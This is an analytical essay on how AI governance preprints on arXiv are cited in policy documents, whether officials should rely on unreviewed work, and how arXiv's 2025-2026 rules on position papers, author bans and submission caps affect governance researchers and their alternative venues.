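Measuring how often officials cite preprints in general would require a large index of policy documents. Overton, the largest, counts think tank reports as policy documents alongside government ones. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, found that only 7.7% of the 17.5 million Overton documents they analysed cited any scholarly work. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of more than 18 million academic publications from 2010 to 2019, usually some time after they were published.

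Neither figure is much evidence about arXiv. Fang and colleagues started from Web of Science, which leaves out papers that exist only as preprints. Overton recognises a scholarly reference by looking it up in Crossref, an agency that registers permanent identifiers for publications. arXiv registers its papers with a different agency, DataCite, so Overton probably misses many papers that are only on arXiv. "Frontier AI Regulation", for example, could have dozens of citations in government documents while Overton shows few or none.

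Indirect influence is even harder to count. In *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied citations from AI policy documents to research articles and classified the routes of influence, distinguishing direct from indirect effects. For example, a ministry might cite the International AI Safety Report for a claim that the report took from a preprint. The preprint would then have influenced the ministry's text without appearing in its references.

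Data from the pandemic suggest that a single citation in a prominent report may matter more than many in minor ones. *Quantifying Policy Responses to a Global Emergency* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2020) mapped which COVID-19 policy documents cited one another. Intergovernmental organisations had written 31% of the documents. The largest cluster of linked documents held 70.3% of the total, but only 18.0% when the intergovernmental ones were excluded. National governments mostly learned of one another's work through bodies such as the World Health Organization.

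### Is it a problem if officials cite unreviewed work?

COVID-19 is a useful comparison because officials needed answers within weeks and researchers were posting huge numbers of preprints. Gao and colleagues examined 7,730 policy documents about the disease from January to May 2020. About a fifth of the scientific papers cited in them had come out that year, more than ten times the rate in other policy documents. Yet officials mostly cited peer-reviewed work, especially from leading medical journals such as the Lancet. Preprint servers such as medRxiv and SSRN had far more COVID-19 papers than the journals, but received fewer policy citations than average.

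This is decent evidence that officials in a hurry still prefer reviewed papers when they can get them. It doesn't show that preprints were unimportant, since a server with thousands of papers can have a low average and still host a few influential ones. (Gao and colleagues also used Overton, but those servers register their papers with Crossref, so the gap that hides arXiv papers probably doesn't explain the result.)

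Officials working on AI often can't choose reviewed work over preprints. Medical journals published enough reviewed work on the virus for governments to use within months, but "Model evaluation for extreme risks" and "Frontier AI Regulation" apparently have no reviewed versions to cite. An official who insisted on peer review would have had to ignore two of the more influential proposals of 2023 or, worse, use them without acknowledgement.

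In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue that AI researchers publish so fast, and with such loose standards for reproducibility, that policymakers cannot tell which risks to prioritize. They think this weakens governments and helps companies that want to steer regulation. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), a review of the harms of large AI models, faced a similar problem. Its search turned up many preprints, some heavily cited, and it warned readers to treat their findings with caution. Many citations can make an unreviewed paper's findings look settled, particularly if the citing papers are also preprints.

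It is unknown how often officials mistake preprints for peer-reviewed papers. Citation studies count references, and nobody seems to have asked officials whether they knew which papers were unreviewed. The mistake is easy to make, since even a specialist think tank has credited arXiv as a paper's publisher.

The main argument for accepting preprints is speed. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed. Their February 2026 report uses evidence published up to December 2025. If they had accepted only journal articles, much of the report would have described models that companies had already replaced.

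A more surprising defence of unreviewed preprints is that review can make the literature less reliable. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a literature in which some papers repeat an AI system's conclusion and careful researchers write the rest. Suppose the AI is wrong, each careful paper has a probability *q* of being right, and a paper that disagrees with the AI has a probability *r* of being accepted by AI reviewers. A summary that follows the majority of accepted papers is then correct only if the share of papers repeating the AI is below 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*)).

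If *q* is 0.8 and reviewers reject half of the dissenting papers, that limit is about 17%, compared with 37.5% on a preprint server that accepts all of them. If reviewers accept fewer than a quarter of the dissenting papers, the summary is wrong no matter how few papers repeat the AI. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the reader takes in the whole literature and that the reviewers share the AI's mistakes. An official who relies on one convenient preprint can be misled even if most papers are right.

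This suggests that officials should worry less about peer review and more about whether anyone has tried to confirm a paper's claims. US agencies already have a reason to check, because Executive Order 14303, signed in May 2025, directs them to base decisions on reproducible, transparent science. A preprint with public code and data could meet that standard more easily than a journal article without them. "Frontier AI Regulation" has no data to reproduce, so an agency would need to check a paper like it in another way, such as asking critics of the proposal to respond.

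Officials could also tell readers what kind of sources they rely on. The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk beside references with ties to the AI industry. A second symbol could mark papers that had not passed peer review when cited. Adding it would take little effort, and it would stay with the claim when another government copied it.

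## How arXiv tightened its rules, and whether governance work fits, 2025 to 2026

On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped considering position papers and review articles unless a journal or conference had already peer reviewed and accepted them. Authors must include proof of acceptance with the submission, and workshop review generally doesn't count. arXiv announced the change in *Attention Authors*. Three more restrictions followed within a year, but this one matters most to AI governance researchers because so many of their papers argue for a course of action.

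arXiv's main reason was volume. In the announcement, which 404 Media quoted at length, arXiv said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. Language models had made them easy to produce, and many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The Decoder reported that arXiv lacks the resources to check quality in depth, so it is relying on journals and conferences to do it. They have a flood of their own to deal with. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) cites a Forbes report that submissions to one journal had risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch and that the writing had got worse.

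arXiv also said that this was technically not a new policy, because position papers and review articles had never been on its list of accepted content. Moderators had let them in at their discretion, if they were of academic interest and came from a known researcher. This is accurate but slightly misleading. *Policies for specific content types* doesn't name them among the excluded types either, although it does exclude opinion pieces, and authors had seen arXiv post such papers for years. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, call the rule a de facto change, which seems fair.

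### How much governance work the rule covers

The Decoder reported that the change does not affect regular research papers, including those on the social impact of technology. The phrase "regular research papers" favours a narrow reading, that the statement only clarifies that empirical research on society won't be mistaken for position papers. A broader reading would exempt most papers in cs.CY, the category for computers and society, even if they argue for a policy.

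Elazar and Antoniak tried to measure what the rule would cover. They had a language model read the titles and abstracts of about 138,000 computer science papers posted since 2020 and pick out the reviews, surveys and position papers. They also estimated how many papers contained AI-generated text. The table shows five of the ten categories they examined.

| Category | Review or position papers | AI-generated text |
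|---|---|---|
| Computers and Society | 49.2% | 20.2% |
| Software Engineering | 23.4% | 10.6% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 15.8% | 13.0% |
| Machine Learning | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| Computer Vision | 2.4% | 7.0% |

Reviews and position papers made up 59.7% of papers labelled "safety research", but that label comes from a general index of research topics and may cover more than AI safety.

Elazar and Antoniak conclude that cs.CY could lose about half its papers. That estimate is probably too high, because some authors could have shown proof of peer review and because it doesn't account for research on social impact. The language model may also be less accurate on governance papers than on others. Elazar and Antoniak developed and tested their method on 200 papers, half chosen for words such as "survey" or "overview" and half for words such as "experimental" or "dataset". A legal analysis of the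 EU's AI Act might contain none of these. But even if the true figure were half as large, cs.CY would lose about ten times the share of its papers that computer vision would.

According to a contact of theirs inside arXiv, an automated filter first screens papers by title and abstract alone, then passes any it flags to a human moderator. So an abstract that opens with "we argue" is probably riskier than one that opens with a finding, even if the two papers are equally original.

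arXiv posted "Compute Trends", "Model evaluation for extreme risks" and "Frontier AI Regulation" before the rule existed. It has never had to rule on them under the new practice, so the following are guesses about what a moderator would decide today.

- **"Compute Trends"** would pass. It reports a new dataset and estimates doubling times from it.
- **"Model evaluation for extreme risks"** would probably need peer review first. It has no new data, and its purpose is to persuade developers and regulators to adopt a kind of testing. Its primary category is cs.AI, so it would also be harder to present as research on society.
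- **"Frontier AI Regulation"** could go either way. It is about technology and public policy, which is what cs.CY is for, but it proposes a regulatory regime and reports no new findings. A moderator who read the exemption narrowly would reject it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is some evidence that arXiv doesn't always apply the rule strictly. It summarises existing research, so it is a review article in the ordinary sense, and it came from a government series, not a journal or conference. arXiv posted it in cs.CY in February 2026, almost four months after the rule came in. Moderators may have counted it as research on the social impact of technology, or made an exception for a report with government backing. An unknown author can't count on the same treatment for a literature survey.

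### Is it a good rule?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objects that the position-paper rule is hardest on young authors and people without much compute or publishing experience. He seems to be right, because a student can write a position paper without much compute, but getting it through peer review means knowing which venues take such papers and waiting months for a decision.

arXiv's reply is that its volunteers cannot sort the good papers from the bad at this volume. The old arrangement wasn't kind to newcomers either, since moderators were making exceptions for researchers they recognised. A newcomer whose paper a conference has accepted can now at least prove that it deserves a hearing.

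A different objection is that the rule misses most AI-written papers. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that computer science had about 12,000 review and position papers on arXiv in 2025 and 141,000 others. A commercial detector flagged 43.3% of the reviews and position papers as AI-generated, compared with 23.3% of the rest, but because there are so many more ordinary papers, they account for almost six times as many of the flagged ones. (The paper gives 26,801 against 4,783. Its percentages and totals actually multiply out to about 33,000 and 5,200, but the ratio is still around six to one.)

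These figures weaken arXiv's case less than they appear to. They cover only papers that arXiv posted, because Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on submissions and didn't get it. That leaves out the papers that moderators wasted time reading and rejecting. Elazar and Antoniak also ran their detector on abstracts. When they ran it on the full text of 430 flagged papers, it flagged only 57.9% again, so many authors may have used AI only to write the abstract.

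Another argument for the rule is that it saves moderators time. They can check for proof of acceptance in a minute or so, whereas deciding whether a survey adds anything to its field takes expertise and a careful read. But the test is crude for cs.CY, where one paper may review the literature, report some data and argue for a policy.

### Endorsements, bans and a monthly cap

In January 2026, arXiv tightened its endorsement rule by ending the exception for university email addresses. One independent governance researcher reported sending three requests for endorsement and getting no reply. This shows how the system can fail an outsider, but it may have little to do with the January change, because most independent researchers had no university address and would have needed an endorser anyway. The change may have indirectly made endorsements harder for them to get, since academics new to arXiv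 now send requests to the same endorsers.

In May, as 404 Media reported, Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced one-year bans for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. His examples included references to papers that don't exist and comments from the model to the author. CERN Courier (2026) gives another example, a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers.

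Governance authors have particular reason to be careful because their papers often cite dozens of statutes, reports and web pages, and are often written by large teams. arXiv holds each author responsible for the whole text, so if one contributor includes an invented reference, a team of 24 could apparently all lose access for a year. Authors can otherwise avoid the ban easily by checking that their references exist and deleting the model's remarks, even if their argument makes no sense. The research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but warned that arXiv might be unable to police it at scale.

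arXiv's independence from Cornell in July 2026 doesn't seem to explain the tighter rules, most of which came earlier.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a calendar month and three papers under consideration at once. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Moderators used to restrict only the occasional submitter who sent in far more than a person could plausibly write. September's record 40,363 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors was sending in many poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks.

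Few governance researchers write three papers a month, so the cap seldom affects them directly. But theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, noted that the limit applies across all categories and includes rejected submissions. If moderators reject a paper from cs.CY and the author tries again in econ.GN, the economics category, those two submissions use up the month's allowance. arXiv also warns that it will look more closely at later submissions from anyone whose work it has declined.

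### What happened to submissions

The cap has not reduced total submissions so far. In October 2026, the first month of the cap, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Monthly submissions had taken eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then doubled again in about two years.

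If everyone kept to two submissions, at least 21,076 different people must have submitted something that month. Perhaps most of the growth comes from many people submitting one or two papers each, in which case a cap on the most prolific won't slow it much. Or co-authors may be taking turns, since the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted on the second day that large collaborations would get around it this way. One month is too short to tell, and the cap could still help moderators if it reduces the number of bad papers, even if the total keeps rising.

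It is also unclear how many of the extra papers reach readers. The blogger paulgp compared several sources of research papers and found that growth had picked up much less than talk of a deluge would suggest. In machine learning, it was 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026, whereas arXiv's September totals imply about 40% a year over the second period. arXiv's totals include papers that moderators later reject, which may explain part of the gap. If so, the volunteer moderators are still keeping out many of the extra papers, but the work is a heavy burden on them.

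### Can readers check a policy argument?

arXiv's system depends on readers to find the mistakes that moderators don't look for. This works reasonably well in physics. Someone who doubts a derivation can go through it line by line, and someone who doubts a measurement can often reanalyse the data. Quantitative forecasting papers are similar, since a reader can recalculate figures such as the doubling times in "Compute Trends".

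Readers can check only part of "Frontier AI Regulation" in this way. They can confirm its account of how quickly Meta's LLaMA model spread, but whether licensing would prevent more harm than it caused by protecting large companies is a prediction about a system that did not exist when the paper was written. Rereading the paper also wouldn't settle how much competition to give up for safety, since people who agreed on that prediction could still disagree about the tradeoff.

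arXiv's readers are also the wrong people to catch some of the likely errors. A machine learning researcher would spot a false claim about how companies train models. The same researcher might not notice that a proposed agency would duplicate the powers of an existing one, or that a court would probably strike the rule down. A law journal's readers have the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

The contrast with physics is only partial. Physicists also take a good deal on trust, since hardly anyone can rebuild a particle detector, and many governance papers contain measurements that anyone can check. Elazar and Antoniak's paper, for example, criticises an arXiv rule and recommends a different policy, but most of it is counting. arXiv posted the paper less than three months after introducing that rule.

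Referees can usefully catch a misread statute or an obvious objection that a paper ignores, but they can't tell whether a licensing regime would work. So the comparison with physics is a good reason for arXiv to be wary of policy arguments, but a weaker reason to believe that a paper is sound once a conference has accepted it.

Published criticism would help readers more, and arXiv already allows it. A critic can post a comment on an arXiv paper, even if the comment doesn't stand on its own, and the paper's authors can post a reply. Each critic gets one comment per paper and continues the exchange by revising it. If governance researchers used this more, an official who found a proposal on arXiv could also find the best case against it.

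The October 2025 rule makes such comments more useful. The unreviewed proposals of 2023 will stay online permanently, but critics may now have to get a full-length argument against one of them through peer review before posting it. So a comment may be the only quick way to reply on arXiv, provided that moderators don't treat it as an opinion piece.

### Other places to publish

The rule covers only the computer science section. An economist can still post in econ.GN without proof of peer review, though arXiv excludes opinion pieces there too. Moderators can also move a paper they think belongs elsewhere. arXiv has said other sections may adopt the same practice if AI-written reviews and position papers increase similarly there.

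The most direct way to get a position paper onto arXiv now is to have it accepted at a conference. ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine learning conferences, have both run tracks for position papers, and acceptance there should satisfy the rule. But each conference has one deadline a year and takes months to decide, so a paper responding to a government consultation could easily reach arXiv after the consultation closes.

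SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, looks like a natural alternative. Its *Moderation Policy* admits essays, reviews and critiques as well as original research, and moderators aim to post papers within three days. It has had the same trouble as arXiv with AI-generated papers, though on a much smaller scale. It accepted 3,162 papers in 2025, fewer than arXiv received every three days, on average, in September 2026.

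In November 2025, SocArXiv paused new submissions on AI topics for 90 days, including papers about AI models and theories about the future of AI. It made exceptions for papers accepted by peer-reviewed journals and for empirical social science about AI in society, such as a study of how local councils use chatbots. The pause probably covered forecasts of when AI will outperform people. Within about a month, people writing AI policy proposals without peer review had lost much of their access to both arXiv and SocArXiv. SocArXiv has also narrowed its scope to social science and now requires submitters to link an ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers.

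When SocArXiv released an AI policy in March 2026, it discussed the danger that AI systems would learn from AI-written papers and produce still more of them. It thought it might be especially exposed because it gives unreviewed work a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a document look like part of the scholarly record.

University repositories offer a DOI with fewer obstacles, but only to members of the university. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, advertised itself to Stanford authors whose reviews and position papers arXiv would no longer take. Staff at most think tanks can't use these repositories, and few people browse them for new work on AI policy.

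SSRN is probably the best general substitute for arXiv. Policy arguments fit there, and because SSRN uses Crossref, citations in government documents are easier to trace. paulgp found that SSRN was the only venue where growth had clearly accelerated. Some of the new papers may be ones that authors would once have put on arXiv. Others may be the AI-written papers that arXiv is trying to keep out, in which case SSRN may tighten its own rules.

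Publishing on their own website works for organisations that already have an audience, such as Epoch AI, but when the newcomers Casper is worried about do the same, their papers usually go unread.

None of these alternatives puts a paper in the arXiv mailings that machine learning researchers receive. An author who needs both speed and that readership could post the paper on SSRN immediately, submit it to a conference, and add it to arXiv if the conference accepts it. If the paper has original data, it may be easier to post the analysis on arXiv right away and publish the policy argument separately.
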